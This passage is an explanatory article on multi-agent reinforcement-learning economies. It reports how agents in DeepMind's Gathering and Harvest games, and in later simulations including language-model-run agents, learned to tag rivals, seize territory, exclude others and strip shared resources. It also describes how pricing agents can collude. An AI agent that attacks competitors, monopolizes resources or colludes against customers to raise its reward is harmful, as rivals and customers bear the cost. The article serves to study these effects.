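# Resource Hoarding and Aggression Learned by Agents in Multi-Agent Reinforcement-Learning Economies

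## Reinforcement learning, scarce resources and social dilemmas

In multi-agent reinforcement learning, several artificial agents learn by trial and error in a shared environment, each adjusting its behaviour to increase a numerical reward. Since 2017 researchers have used it to build small artificial economies in which agents gather food, harvest a common stock, trade or set prices. In several of these economies, agents learned to disable rivals or keep them away from a resource, although the designers rewarded them only for what they collected or earned. Can an agent rewarded only for its gains learn to attack its rivals or shut them out? And would the same happen with a commercial agent, an AI system that sells, prices, buys or negotiates for a business and whose owner judges it on revenue or profit? The evidence ranges from grid-world games in which agents gather apples to 2026 simulations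 in which language models, the text-generating systems behind chatbots, run rival vending businesses. These agents have little in common beyond competition, so comparing them requires a few precise terms.

### How an agent learns from reward

At each step, an agent observes part of its surroundings, takes an action and receives a number called the reward. Its policy is the rule it uses to choose an action based on what it observes. In most of the cases here, the policy is a neural network, a large mathematical function whose adjustable settings, called weights, change during training. The agent tries different actions without being shown the correct one, and training makes the actions that were followed by more reward more likely.

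More reward means more over time, and future rewards count for less than present ones. If the agent receives r₀ now, r₁ at the next step and so on, it tries to maximize

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

where γ, the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1. The textbook overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) has a worked case: with γ at 0.99, a reward of 1 that lies 15 steps away is worth 0.86 today, and one that lies 17 steps away is worth 0.84. With γ at 0 only the immediate reward counts. One can also read γ as the chance that the game goes on for another step, so that 0.99 corresponds to an expected life of about a hundred steps.

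Discounting matters for aggression because harming a rival seldom brings an immediate reward. Suppose an agent can give up one apple now to drive off a competitor, and thereby collect two extra apples 25 steps later. At γ = 0.99, those two apples have a discounted value of about 1.56, so the agent does better to attack. At γ = 0.9, their value is about 0.14, so it does better to pick the one apple now.

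How does an action that earns nothing come to look attractive to a learner that starts out knowing nothing? The method in the two best-known early studies is Q-learning. Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, used it for the apple-gathering game, and Perolat, Beattie and colleagues (2017), in *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation*, for a game about a shared, regrowing stock. Both teams worked largely at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. The agent keeps an estimate, Q(o, a), of the discounted reward that will follow if it takes action a on observing o and then acts as well as it can. After every step the algorithm corrects the estimate:

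Q(o, a) ← Q(o, a) + α [ r + γ · max Q(o′, a′) − Q(o, a) ]

Here r is the reward just received, o′ is the next observation, the maximum is over the actions a′ available to the agent there, and α is a small step size. One action, called tagging, fires a beam that removes a rival from the game for a while and earns no reward in itself. Suppose the agent's estimate for firing is 2, and its best estimate for the situation afterwards, with the rival gone and the apples free, is 5. With α at 0.1 and γ at 0.99, the correction is 0.1 × (0 + 4.95 − 2), which raises the estimate for firing to 2.295. With repetition, it approaches 4.95. If the estimate for walking to the nearest apple is 4, the agent will eventually prefer to fire. (These figures are invented, but the rule is the one that Leibo and colleagues used.) The agent learns to fire without any reward for hostility, because the update passes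 the value of uncontested apples back to the action that makes them available.

The agent must first fire the beam by accident. In both studies it acted entirely at random at the start of training, and the share of random actions then fell steadily to one in ten. The phrase "a reward for earning alone" therefore needs qualifying, because the designers made the beam one of eight possible actions and random trial was bound to find it.

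### Several learners in one world

The standard description of such a world is a Markov game, which the survey *Deep Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2021) traces to Lloyd Shapley's stochastic games of 1953 and Michael Littman's work of 1994. The world is at every moment in some state: where each player stands, which apples are on the ground. All agents act at the same time. The state and their joint action together fix the probabilities of the next state, and each agent then receives a reward of its own. Written out, as in *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas* (2025), agent i learns a policy that maximizes

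Rᵢ = E [ Σ γᵗ rᵢ(aₜ, sₜ) ]

where sₜ is the state at step t, aₜ is the list of everybody's actions and E denotes the average over chance. Agent i controls only one entry in that list, so its income depends on what the others do and on the state in which they leave the world. In most of these games the agent also has only a partial view. In the apple-gathering game it sees fifteen squares ahead and ten to each side, and a rival beyond that range might as well not exist.

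Each agent has its own reward, and these rewards need not be opposed. In chess, one side's gain is the other's loss, so learning to hurt the opponent is just part of learning to play. The games that matter here are general-sum, meaning that the players' rewards can rise or fall together. Aggression that appears in such a game is a finding, because the rules do not by themselves make one agent's loss another's gain.

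Most of the early experiments used independent learners. Each agent trains on its own reward with a single-agent algorithm and treats the other agents as part of the environment. The approach is simple and scales to many agents, but the algorithm assumes that the environment's rules stay fixed, while the other agents keep changing as they learn. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists the approach under "useful but dangerous", though it also cites good results in some cooperative and competitive tasks, especially with added stabilizing techniques.

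Leibo and colleagues regard this instability as a feature, though it is a defect for someone who wants the best possible agent. They set out to describe what happens when learners of a given kind meet, and real competitors also change while others are adapting to them. They acknowledge that their agents do not reason about one another's learning and that the model covers only behaviour that arises by habit. Perolat and colleagues add that their agents cannot bargain, build a consensus or appeal to an official. This limits what the experiments can show about a commercial agent built on a language model, which can write to a competitor to offer a truce or make a threat.

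### Greed, fear and the Prisoner's Dilemma

Whether rivals end up fighting depends a good deal on the structure of the payoffs, and game theorists have a compact notation for that structure. Two players each choose to cooperate or to defect, and four payoffs describe everything that can happen to one of them:

- R, the reward when both cooperate;
- P, the punishment when both defect;
- S, the sucker's payoff for cooperating with a defector;
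- T, the temptation payoff for defecting on a cooperator.

In the formulation that Leibo and colleagues adopt, the game is a social dilemma if R > P, R > S, 2R > T + S, and at least one of two motives to defect is present. The first is greed (T > R), where exploiting a cooperator yields a higher payoff than cooperating with it. The second is fear (P > S), where defecting against a defector yields a higher payoff than cooperating with it. The condition 2R > T + S rules out games in which the players would do at least as well by taking turns exploiting each other.

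Three classic games differ in which motive they contain. The payoffs are those that Leibo and colleagues print.

| Game | R | P | S | T | Greed (T − R) | Fear (P − S) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 3 | 1 | 0 | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Chicken | 3 | 0 | 1 | 4 | 1 | −1 |
| Stag Hunt | 4 | 1 | 0 | 3 | −1 | 1 |

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a player whose opponent cooperates gets 3 by cooperating and 4 by defecting. If the opponent defects, the player gets 0 by cooperating and 1 by defecting. Defecting is better by one point either way, so both players defect and each gets 1, when each could have had 3 if both had cooperated. The payoffs also meet the general conditions for a social dilemma: 3 exceeds 1, 3 exceeds 0, and twice 3 exceeds 4 + 0. Mutual defection is the game's only Nash equilibrium, a combination of choices from which no player can gain by changing its own choice alone.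 Mutual cooperation is not an equilibrium, because either player could raise its payoff from 3 to 4 by defecting.

In Chicken, the dilemma comes only from greed, because a player facing a defector earns 1 by giving way and 0 by defecting too. In the Stag Hunt, it comes only from fear, and two players who trusted each other would have no reason to defect. Assurances about a rival's conduct can therefore resolve a Stag Hunt, but they would not remove the greed in Chicken.

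Greed and fear here refer to differences between payoffs, not emotions. Kitts, Leal and colleagues (2016) stress this in *Greed and Fear in Network Reciprocity*, where they apply the terms to companies. They simulated cooperation on a real network of about 2,400 large American corporations linked through shared directors. Greed and fear had different effects on how far cooperation spread, although every simulated firm responded to both in the same way. The firms copied successful neighbours by a fixed rule, so the result concerns payoffs and networks, not how real boards behave.

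Competition in a market or an orchard happens over many steps, by degrees, and with incomplete information about the other side, so a single choice between cooperating and defecting models it poorly. Leibo and colleagues therefore defined the sequential social dilemma, in which cooperating and defecting are whole policies that an agent must learn. To test whether a game is one, they choose a measurable trait, such as how often an agent fires its beam. Policies below one threshold count as cooperative, policies above another count as defecting, and those in between count as neither. The researchers then play the policies against each other many times, average the returns to get the payoffs R, P, S and T, and check whether these satisfy the social dilemma inequalities. They choose both the trait and the thresholds, so what counts as defection in these studies depends on those choices. The payoffs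 also leave out how hard each policy is to learn, such as the extra skill needed to aim at a moving rival compared with walking to an apple.

With many players, the same trap becomes the common-pool resource problem. A fishery or a pasture is open to all because it is difficult to keep anyone out, and whatever one user takes is gone for the others. Suppose that landing one more fish today is worth 1 to a boat but reduces the value of the future catch by 3. Ten boats share that loss, 0.3 each, so every boat keeps fishing. A boat that held back would give up its fish and still bear its share of the damage done by the rest. If the water were fenced and given to one owner, that owner would bear the whole loss of 3 and leave the fish alone. Perolat and colleagues explain that a fenced resource becomes a private good, which its owner has a reason to look after. Excluding others can therefore preserve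 a resource while impoverishing the people shut out, and a judgement on exclusion has to consider both effects.

### Attacking, excluding, stockpiling and colluding

Four kinds of behaviour need separate names because they require different evidence and harm different parties. Reports on these experiments tend to call them all "aggression" or "hoarding".

Attacking a rival means harming or removing it. In the apple-gathering game, researchers measure attacks by the rate of beam use, including beams that miss. Two agents can attack each other repeatedly without either gaining lasting control of anything.

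Exclusion means keeping rivals from a resource. An agent can do this by force, but also without attacking anyone, for example by building walls, occupying the only doorway, signing an exclusive supply contract or setting a price that competitors cannot match. When exclusion leaves one party with most of a resource or market, it is called monopolizing, regardless of the method used.

Hoarding ordinarily means stockpiling more of something than one is using, so that others go without. This requires goods that can be stored. In both 2017 games, an apple gives its reward and disappears from the map as soon as an agent collects it, so agents cannot build up a store. Hoarding in those games can only mean controlling access to the places where apples grow, and a headline about agents that "hoard food" misdescribes what the software allowed. Experiments can show stockpiling only in environments with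 inventories, tradable goods or cash.

Collusion differs from the other three in that the rivals benefit. It means keeping prices above the competitive level, by agreement or by learned habit, where the competitive price is the one at which no seller gains by changing its own price alone. For two sellers in the scheme above, R is what each earns when both keep prices high, T is what one earns by undercutting the other, and P is what each earns after both have cut prices. Sellers who keep prices high are cooperating in the social-dilemma sense, but their customers pay more, and the table does not include customers' payoffs. An agent that scores as cooperative can therefore still do harm, and a market in which rival agents never attack one another may be a cause for concern.

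### Reward, earlier training and instruction

If an agent drives a competitor out, the behavior may come from the reward in the environment, from training before the agent entered that environment, or from the task instruction, and the remedy depends on the source.

The 2017 agents are the clearest example of how reward shapes behaviour. They began untrained, moving at random, and received no instructions, so the behaviour they learned came from the reward and the rules of the game, including the actions the designers made available. Researchers can test this by changing the reward or the supply of apples, training new agents and seeing whether their behaviour changes.

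A language model's weights usually stay fixed during a simulation. The model may change its strategy after reading its own sales figures, but its profits are not used to train it. Its behavior has to come from its earlier training, which includes a vast amount of human writing about business and war, and from the instruction it is given for the task. Two comparisons help to separate these influences. The first gives different models the same instruction, and the second gives one model different instructions, such as "maximize profit at any cost" and "run a sound business". If a model turns ruthless only under the first wording, it is following its instruction, and the concern is with whoever writes the instruction. Ruthlessness under both wordings would point to the training.

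The owner of a commercial agent may judge it on revenue without having trained it on revenue. If the agent is a frozen model with a sales target in its instructions, the mechanism in the Q-learning example, which credits the act of removing a rival with the value of the rival's absence, does not operate. If the business later trains the model on its sales results, the mechanism can operate in a model that already contains knowledge of price wars.

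## The apple-gathering game: agents that disable a rival when food is scarce

A Q-learning agent can learn to value removing a rival, and how much it values this depends on how much it gains from the rival's absence. Leibo and colleagues built the apple-gathering game, which they call Gathering, to vary that gain without changing the reward function.

### Rules and training

Two agents collect apples on a shared two-dimensional grid. Each apple is worth one point and grows back a fixed number of steps after an agent collects it. An agent can also fire a beam straight ahead, and two hits remove the rival from the game for a set time. Hits don't change either agent's score, so firing can only benefit an agent by giving it better access to apples.

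Each apple in Gathering grows back on its timer however fast the agents pick, so they cannot exhaust the patch by overharvesting. In the commons game of the next section, the stock can run out, and agents seize territory around it.

Each agent has its own deep Q-network, a neural network that takes what the agent sees and produces a Q estimate for each of the eight actions. The input is an image of 16 by 21 squares in three colours, in which the agent itself is blue and its opponent red. The input has no label marking the red square as a competitor and no description of what the beam does, so the network has to learn the meaning of both from the apples the agent goes on to collect. The network is very small, with two hidden layers of 32 units. Training ran for 40 million steps, or 40,000 episodes of 1,000 steps each. Each agent stores its recent experience, by default the last 100,000 steps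 (roughly 100 episodes), and learns from random samples of it.

The researchers measured aggression as the number of shots an agent fired divided by the time both agents were in play. Without the division, an agent that kept its rival off the field for most of the episode would look peaceful, because it would have nobody to shoot at. Random actions also keep this measure above zero during training. Even at the end, one step in ten is random, and one random action in eight is the beam, so an agent that had learned to ignore its rival would still fire about once in 80 steps.

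### Scarcity and the length of removal

The researchers varied two settings and trained new agents under each combination. The first was the time an apple takes to grow back, which controls how scarce food is. The second was the number of steps a tagged agent stays out of the game. They call this second setting the "cost of conflict", although a longer removal benefits the attacker by giving it more time alone with the apples.

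Agents became highly aggressive where apples were slow to return or tagged agents were removed for a long time. They fired less where apples were plentiful or removals were short. These differences appeared early and mostly persisted through 40 million steps of training, and when an agent's rate of fire did change with further training, it almost always rose. *Understanding Agent Cooperation*, DeepMind's plain-language account of the work (Leibo, Lanctot and colleagues, 2017), describes the same pattern, in which agents coexist and collect as many apples as they can when there are enough, but learn to tag each other to gain time alone as apples become fewer.

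### When an attack pays

A small calculation with invented numbers shows why scarcity has this effect. Suppose an agent can pick at most one apple per step, a removed agent stays out for 25 steps, and finding the rival and hitting it twice takes 5 steps, during which the attacker picks nothing.

Suppose a field has ten apple sites that each refill after 20 steps, so it supplies 0.5 apples a step. Two peaceful agents that split this get 0.25 apples a step each, or 7.5 over 30 steps. An agent that tags its rival collects nothing for the first 5 steps, then takes the whole supply for the other 25 and ends with 12.5 apples, 5 more than a peaceful agent.

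If the sites instead refill after 5 steps, the field supplies 2 apples a step. Each peaceful agent then picks one apple a step, its maximum rate, and ends with 30. The attacker ends with 25, because it misses 5 apples while aiming and cannot pick any faster once the rival is gone.

| Apples supplied per step | Peaceful agent, 30 steps | Attacker, 30 steps | Gain from attacking |
|---|---|---|---|
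| 0.25 | 3.75 | 6.25 | +2.5 |
| 0.5 | 7.5 | 12.5 | +5 |
| 1 | 15 | 25 | +10 |
| 1.5 | 22.5 | 25 | +2.5 |
| 2 | 30 | 25 | −5 |

Attacking breaks even when the field yields about 1.67 apples a step. The gain is largest at 1 apple a step, which is just enough to keep one picker busy, so a second picker takes half of the first one's apples. Below that, the absolute gain is smaller, but the attacker still gets two thirds more than a peaceful agent would.

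The attacker also gains more the longer its rival is removed. At 0.5 apples a step, the gain is 0.25 × (L − 5) apples, where L is the number of steps the rival stays away. If L is 5, the attacker only recovers what it missed while aiming. If L is 100, it gains almost 24 apples. The calculation leaves out a lot, most importantly that the rival may dodge or shoot back. In the real game, both agents are learning to do these things at once.

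### From trained agents to a Prisoner's Dilemma

Leibo and colleagues then asked whether Gathering meets the social-dilemma inequalities. They used agents trained with plentiful apples and short removals as cooperators, because these had learned to fire little, and agents trained with scarce apples and long removals as defectors. They estimated the four payoffs by pairing agents drawn from these two groups, separately for every combination of apple supply and removal time.

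Some combinations produced no dilemma. Where the inequalities held, the game was usually a Prisoner's Dilemma, with both greed and fear present. Greed arises because an agent that removes a peaceful rival has all the apples to itself. Fear arises because an agent facing an attacker does better by firing back. Two attackers typically take turns tagging each other, so each gets some time alone with the apples, while an agent that never fires at an aggressive rival gets no such time.

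The invented numbers reproduce this. At 0.5 apples a step, mutual peace gives R = 7.5 and attacking a peaceful rival gives T = 12.5. The victim keeps only its share from the 5 steps before the beam hits, so S = 1.25. If both attack and each has an even chance of hitting first, the average is P = 6.25. Greed (T − R) and fear (P − S) both equal 5, and the remaining conditions also hold. At 2 apples a step, the payoffs are R = 30, T = 25, P = 12.5 and S = 5. This removes greed but leaves fear, so the toy game becomes a Stag Hunt, in which an agent no longer gains by attacking a peaceful rival but still does better attacking a hostile one than staying peaceful.

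The measured payoffs may not reflect aggression alone. The researchers sorted agents by where they had trained, and agents trained with scarce apples may differ from those trained with plenty in more than their readiness to fire, for instance in how they search for food. Pairing agents that had not trained together may also have affected the scores. In *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), including several of the same researchers, trained pairs of independent learners in separate runs that differed only in their random starting point, then swapped partners between runs. In Laser Tag, a grid game that awards a point for each tag, the swapped pairs scored between 34 and 72 per cent less than pairs that had learned together, with larger losses on larger maps, where agents see less of the whole. In an apple-collecting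 game without tagging, the loss was 0.3 per cent.

The estimate of R is probably sound, because two peaceful pickers hardly depend on each other. Partner-swapping could distort P, S and T, which come from encounters in which at least one agent attacks, often against an opponent it has never met. This seems unlikely to remove the dilemma, since the rules themselves give agents reasons for greed and fear, but it could well change which settings count as a Prisoner's Dilemma.

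### Patience, stored experience and network size

Leibo and colleagues varied the agents as well as the environment's apple supply and removal time. Three properties of the agents made a difference.

Patient agents (those with a higher discount factor) attacked more, because an attacker benefits only later, when it can collect apples without interference. In the invented case with 0.5 apples a step, an agent with γ = 0.99 values the 30 steps at 10.6 if it attacks and 6.5 if it keeps picking. With γ = 0.8, attacking is worth 0.8 and picking 1.2, so the agent does not attack. When apples were very abundant in the experiment, even patient agents did not learn to attack, because apples came back faster than one agent could collect them.

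Other work on learning agents finds that patience has the opposite effect. *A brief review of evolutionary game dynamics in the reinforcement learning paradigm* (2026) describes a study of the ordinary Prisoner's Dilemma in which a higher discount factor enlarged clusters of cooperating agents until all of them cooperated. In *Emergence of cooperation* (2026), a simulation of Q-learners that carry reputations, cooperation also rose markedly with the discount factor. These results are compatible with the Gathering result because a higher discount factor gives delayed consequences more weight, and those consequences differ between the games. When partners can respond to an agent's past conduct, defecting reduces the agent's later rewards, and a patient agent takes that into account. The Gathering agents decide from their current view alone and keep no record of who shot whom, so a rival cannot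 remember an attack and retaliate later in the episode, and a successful attacker mostly gains apples.

Agents attacked less when they stored a million steps of experience instead of the default 100,000. The researchers suggest that a larger store contains more encounters with the other agent, which helps an agent learn to dodge more than it helps the other learn to aim. Firing is then less rewarding because agents are harder to hit. This explanation is plausible, but a larger store also holds older experience, so an agent learns partly from a rival that has since changed its behaviour. The experiment does not separate the effect of the amount of experience from the effect of its age.

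Larger networks attacked more, and according to DeepMind they did so at every level of scarcity. Leibo and colleagues attribute this to attacking being harder to learn than gathering. An agent can gather apples well while almost ignoring its rival, but to remove the rival it has to find a moving target, turn to face it and hit it twice. A small network may not have the capacity to learn that, so its agent can look cooperative simply because it hasn't learned to attack effectively.

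### Wolfpack, where larger networks cooperated more

If capacity made agents aggressive in general, it should do so in other games too. The same study includes a second game, Wolfpack, in which two agents play wolves chasing prey. When either wolf touches the prey, every wolf within a set distance, called the capture radius, receives a reward, which is higher if both are near. The rule is based on the idea that two wolves can protect a carcass that a lone wolf might lose to scavengers.

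Here the defecting policy is to hunt alone. The researchers measured it as two minus the average number of wolves present at a capture, which gives 0 if the wolves always capture together and 1 if they never do. A larger bonus for joint captures and a larger capture radius both produced more joint hunting. In some runs the wolves met first and then went after the prey together, and in others one wolf found the prey and waited beside it until its partner arrived.

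In Wolfpack, larger networks hunted alone less often, the opposite of their effect in Gathering. The explanation from Gathering still applies, but here cooperation is the harder skill, because wolves must coordinate to capture the prey together, while a wolf hunting alone can ignore its partner. More stored experience again favoured cooperation, which the researchers attribute to more opportunity to learn joint hunting. More patient agents again defected more. The researchers explain that result only for Gathering, and it is rather puzzling in Wolfpack, since waiting for a partner means giving up a reward now for a larger one later.

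In these two games, agents with more capacity showed more of whichever behaviour was harder to learn, so capability alone does not predict aggression. Wolfpack is not evidence that larger networks become less aggressive, because its defectors harm nobody directly. A lone hunter forgoes a bonus and leaves its partner without a share, but does not disable it.

*Deepmind discovers the prisoners dilemma* (2017), a blog post from the Responsible Intelligent Systems research group at Utrecht University, raised an early objection that these results are trivial. It argued that the outcome obviously depends on the game, since cooperation is the better strategy in some games and not in others, and that more sophisticated strategies only make the difference clearer. (The post reverses the two findings, reporting more cooperation in Gathering and less in Wolfpack.) Leibo and colleagues would agree that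 the outcome depends on the game. They claim that the payoff table alone isn't enough to predict how, because both games contain Prisoner's Dilemmas, yet agents with larger networks cooperate less in Gathering and more in Wolfpack.

The paper's data weaken that reply somewhat. Wolfpack produced all three classic dilemmas, depending on the settings, while Gathering produced mostly Prisoner's Dilemmas, so the two games have equivalent payoff structures only under some settings. The point about difficulty still holds, because a forecast based on payoffs alone would miss the effect of network size.

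The effect of capability can also reverse within a single game when scarcity changes. In *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes*, Johnson (2026) had seven agents repeatedly choose whether to use a shared resource or hold back. In the more elaborate set-ups, small language models of different makes controlled the agents. When the resource could serve fewer than about half of the agents, the simplest population overloaded it least. When it could serve more, populations of varied models that adjusted to results did best, with overload close to zero.

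These agents had no means of attacking anyone, so the study concerns crowding. The comparison also favours the simple population, because its members were built to seek access with the right probability, capacity divided by population, while the others relied on their models' forecasts. Johnson adds that some individuals did well while the system failed, with win rates of 84 per cent at the lowest capacity. But the resource was overloaded in about 92 per cent of those rounds, and the rules then award the win to agents that held back. Most of these winners were therefore avoiding the crowd, unlike an agent that disables a rival to get the resource for itself.

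### A supplied weapon and learning by habit

Gathering isolates a mechanism by leaving out many complications. It has only two players, so an attacker that removes its rival has the whole field to itself, and no third party can profit from the fight. With ten agents, an attacker that removes one rival shares the benefit with eight others. In the invented example at 0.5 apples a step, ten peaceful agents would get 0.05 each, and removing one would raise the attacker's share to about 0.056. Over 25 steps, the attacker would gain 0.14 apples, less than the 0.25 it gives up while aiming. In a larger group, an attack has to bring some other benefit to be worthwhile, such as clearing the immediate neighbourhood.

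The designers also supplied the weapon and made it easy to use. It never runs out, firing it takes one step, and no authority punishes its use. The agents discovered a use for an action they already had. This is still informative, since many real settings contain actions that can harm a competitor, but the experiment does not test whether agents would invent such an action if nobody had provided one.

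Leibo and colleagues limit their model to habit and leave out deliberation, because neuroscientists regard the class of algorithm they use as a leading candidate theory of how animals form habits. A Gathering agent fires because firing in similar views has tended to lead to apples. It does not work out that its rival will retaliate.

### Larger populations and newer agents

Several groups have since built on the game or the idea, but few repeated the original experiment. *Towards Cooperation in Sequential Prisoner's Dilemmas* (2018) used Gathering, with apples regrowing after 40 steps and tagged agents removed for 20, to test a method for bringing about cooperation. It kept the original definition of frequent tagging as defection, so it did not test the effect of scarcity.

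A different game, also called gathering, better tests whether the behaviour depends on having exactly two players. It is one of the demonstrations in *MAgent* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2017), which presented a platform for simulating very large numbers of agents. A population of agents that can move, turn and attack shares a world with limited food. After training, the agents rushed to the food first, and when two came close they tried to kill each other. This fits the idea that attacking in a crowd brings a local benefit. The demonstration describes the behaviour but does not measure it.

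In *Scalable Centralized Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Policy Gradients*, Khan, Zhang and colleagues (2018) trained a single policy for all agents in a similar environment and always supplied 160 pieces of food. With 230 agents, 227 survived an episode on average, and the agents gathered food without killing each other. With 630 agents, only 490 survived. Those near the food rushed in to eat, while those farther away began to kill. This rise in killing when there was less food per agent looks like the Gathering result at a larger scale.

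However, the reward confounds the comparison because agents gained 1 point for attacking as part of a group, as well as 5 points for eating. They lost 0.1 for attacking another agent alone. The scores also suggest that agents earned points from group attacks. The food was worth 800 points in total (160 pieces at 5 points each), but the reported average reward with 230 agents was 946. If the two figures are in the same units, food cannot account for all of the reward, and the bonus for group attacks is the only other positive reward listed. The study can support the claim that crowding changes behaviour, but not that agents rewarded only for food will kill for it.

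How the agents train also matters. *SEA* (2023) used a similar game, with hundreds of agents and food that an agent must strike five times before it can eat. Independent learners either killed others to monopolize the food or stopped competing for it. Many died fighting over the centre of the map, and the group gathered food inefficiently. Agents that shared information about their surroundings during training were more inclined to cooperate, even though each saw only its own neighbourhood when it acted. Independent training, which Leibo and colleagues adopted to keep the learning tractable, may therefore have contributed to the fighting in Gathering too.

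The most recent variant replaces the trained networks with programs. In *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, Gallego (2026) had two commercial language models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, write code to control ten agents in Gathering. Apples returned after 25 steps, and two hits removed an agent for 25 steps. Each model wrote a program that all ten agents ran, then revised it over three rounds based on the results. The models' own weights stayed fixed. In one condition, the model received only the average reward per agent. In the other, it also received four measures of how the group was doing: total yield, equality, how long food remained available, and the number of agents still in play.

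With the reward alone, the models wrote elaborate combat routines that wasted actions, but with the additional measures they wrote programs that divided the field so that each agent collected the apples nearest to it and none attacked. Both conditions carried the same instruction to maximize reward per agent, with neutral wording about the others. The extra measures barely increased the apples collected per step across the group, from 4.58 to 4.59 for Gemini's programs and from 3.47 to 3.53 for Claude's. For Claude, they also raised the equality score from 0.72 to 0.84.

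The combat routines are odd because this version of the game gives agents no reason to fight. Every agent runs the same program, which is scored on the average over all agents, so an apple that one copy takes from another adds nothing to the score. This removes the incentive that drove the 2017 agents. The routines may come from the models' earlier training, which included a great deal of text about games with weapons and may well have included text about this one. They may also come from the toolkit, since Gallego supplied the models with ready-made functions for finding paths and aiming the beam.

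## The commons game: agents that seize territory and keep others out

In the commons game of Perolat and colleagues, unlike in Gathering, agents can destroy the food supply. Twelve agents share a large map, and an apple grows back only while other apples remain nearby. The beam works much as it does in Gathering, except that a single hit removes an agent for 25 steps. Each agent is again a small Q-network, rewarded only for the apples it collects. Later researchers usually call the game Harvest.

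### A stock that can run out

The chance that an empty site grows an apple at any step depends on how many apples hang within two squares of it.

| Apples within two squares | Chance of regrowth per step | Average wait |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | never |
| 1 or 2 | 0.01 | 100 steps |
| 3 or 4 | 0.05 | 20 steps |
| 5 or more | 0.1 | 10 steps |

The map resets after 1,000 steps. Until then, a patch that agents have stripped bare stays bare.

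Harvesters get more apples over an episode if they leave some unpicked. Suppose five apple sites form a plus sign, far from any others, so that each site is within two squares of the other four. If the harvesters always leave three apples, the two empty sites each have a 0.05 chance of regrowth per step, and the patch yields 0.1 apples a step, or about 100 in an episode. If they always leave only one, the four empty sites together yield about 40, and if they take all five, no apples grow back.

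Now suppose the patch has three apples and an agent takes one. The agent gains an apple, but the patch needs about 33 steps to get back to three, and in that time it would otherwise have yielded 3.3 apples. A sole owner would leave the apple alone. If twelve agents share the patch equally, the one that takes the apple loses only about 0.28 apples of future yield, so they face the same problem as the fishing boats.

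Perolat and colleagues first trained a single agent on a small map. It learned to harvest along a nearly optimal route without exhausting the stock. An agent trained this way can therefore learn restraint when it gets the benefit of holding back.

### Four measures of a group

A single agent's reward is a poor guide to the state of the orchard, so the researchers tracked the whole group with four measures. In these measures, N is the number of agents, T is the length of the episode, and Rᵢ is the total reward of agent i.

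- Efficiency is the number of apples that all agents together collect per step, or Σ Rᵢ / T.
- Equality is 1 minus the Gini coefficient, a standard index of inequality: E = 1 − Σᵢ Σⱼ |Rᵢ − Rⱼ| / (2N Σ Rᵢ). It equals 1 when all agents collect the same amount. If one agent of twelve collects everything, it falls to 1/12, or about 0.08.
- Sustainability is the average step at which agents collect their apples. Steady picking through a 1,000-step episode gives about 500, and an orchard that agents strip in the first 200 steps gives less than 200.
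- Peace is the average number of agents in play at each step, which is twelve if nobody tags anyone.

The measure of aggression in Gathering counted shots. Peace falls only when a beam hits an agent, and a single hit takes 25 agent-steps from the group. Equality is calculated separately for each episode, so a group with a different winner every episode scores as badly as one in which the same agent always wins. None of the four measures shows which agent holds which ground, so the researchers needed separate analyses to find territories.

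### Three phases of training

On the open map, the group passed through three phases. In the first, which lasted until about episode 900, the agents began by wandering at random and eating any apples they came across, then gradually learned to head for dense patches. Apples were so plentiful that tagging brought no benefit, so the agents learned not to use the beam, and peace rose. Efficiency was close to its peak, although the agents were still unskilled.

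The second phase began when the agents became good at harvesting. Each one picked as fast as it could, leaving the patches no time to recover, and sustainability dropped sharply. At the low point, they collected less than half as many apples per episode as they had when moving at random. About 500 steps into an episode, the orchard was empty and could not regrow.

The group recovered from about episode 1,500. Agents learned that when apples are very scarce, they can tag a neighbour to get the apples it would have taken. Agents in Gathering had learned the same thing under scarcity set by the researchers, but here the agents had caused the scarcity themselves. They gradually began tagging each other when apples were more plentiful too, so peace fell steadily. Meanwhile, efficiency and sustainability rose to slightly above their original levels, and the stock lasted through whole episodes.

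### Why fighting brought the apples back

A tagged agent picks nothing for 25 steps, so constant tagging has the same effect as a smaller population. Keeping four of the twelve agents out of play at all times would take 160 hits per episode, or about 13 per agent. With fewer harvesters, more patches keep the three or more apples they need for fast regrowth. Perolat and colleagues describe this as bringing the effective population below the number that the environment can support. Each agent had learned to get rid of competitors, and the stock recovered as a side effect.

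To test whether the beam was responsible, the researchers ran the same experiment with tagging disabled. Sustainability ended considerably lower, and agents frequently used up the apples before the episode ended. This supports the explanation, but disabling the beam stops agents from both thinning out the population and guarding territory, so the comparison can't separate the two effects.

The recovery may also depend on the details of the game. Wu (2026), in *Gossip Agents*, trained ten independent Q-learners in a version of Harvest that also has a time-out beam. With apples as the only reward, the average return peaked near 67 early in training and then fell to roughly 50, while sustainability fell from about 480 to 260. These agents reproduced the collapse but did not recover from it. They could see only five squares in each direction, whereas the 2017 agents saw twenty squares ahead.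 A shorter view may make it harder to drive off a rival before it reaches the apples, but the two set-ups differ in too many other ways to be sure of the cause.

### One agent with a beam among twelve

Perolat and colleagues tested whether agents could learn to hold territory by letting only one of the twelve tag others. That agent learned to stay in a particular area and use its tagging beam to keep the others out. When the researchers repeated the experiment with several random starting points, the tagging agents covered less of the map than the others but collected more apples.

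The tagging agent generally kept the stock healthy inside its territory, as expected from the example of the fenced fishery. The eleven agents without a beam generally stripped the rest, which was most of the map.

Similar territories exist outside simulations. Perolat and colleagues cite lobster fisheries, where fishers divide up the water, and laboratory experiments in which people harvesting a similar on-screen orchard split it into turfs. The participants in those cases had broadly similar means of defending their ground, whereas in this simulation the researchers gave only one agent a beam. The simulation shows how an agent uses exclusive power once it has it. The researchers used walls to examine separately whether agents with equal power can exclude one another.

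### Walls, doors and the first to learn

In the next experiment all twelve agents could tag, and walls divided the map into regions. The researchers built four versions. In the first, each region had a single entrance. The second kept the single entrances but packed the apples closer together in the top left region, so they regrew faster there. In the third, each region had two extra entrances. The fourth had no interior walls. The first, third and fourth maps had apples in the same places, so only the difficulty of keeping others out varied between them.

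Outcomes were more unequal on maps where exclusion was easier. Early in training, one agent happened to be the first to learn how to keep others out of a region, and it took most of the reward, though no agent had been given better equipment than the rest. In the first section's terms, this is monopolizing by force.

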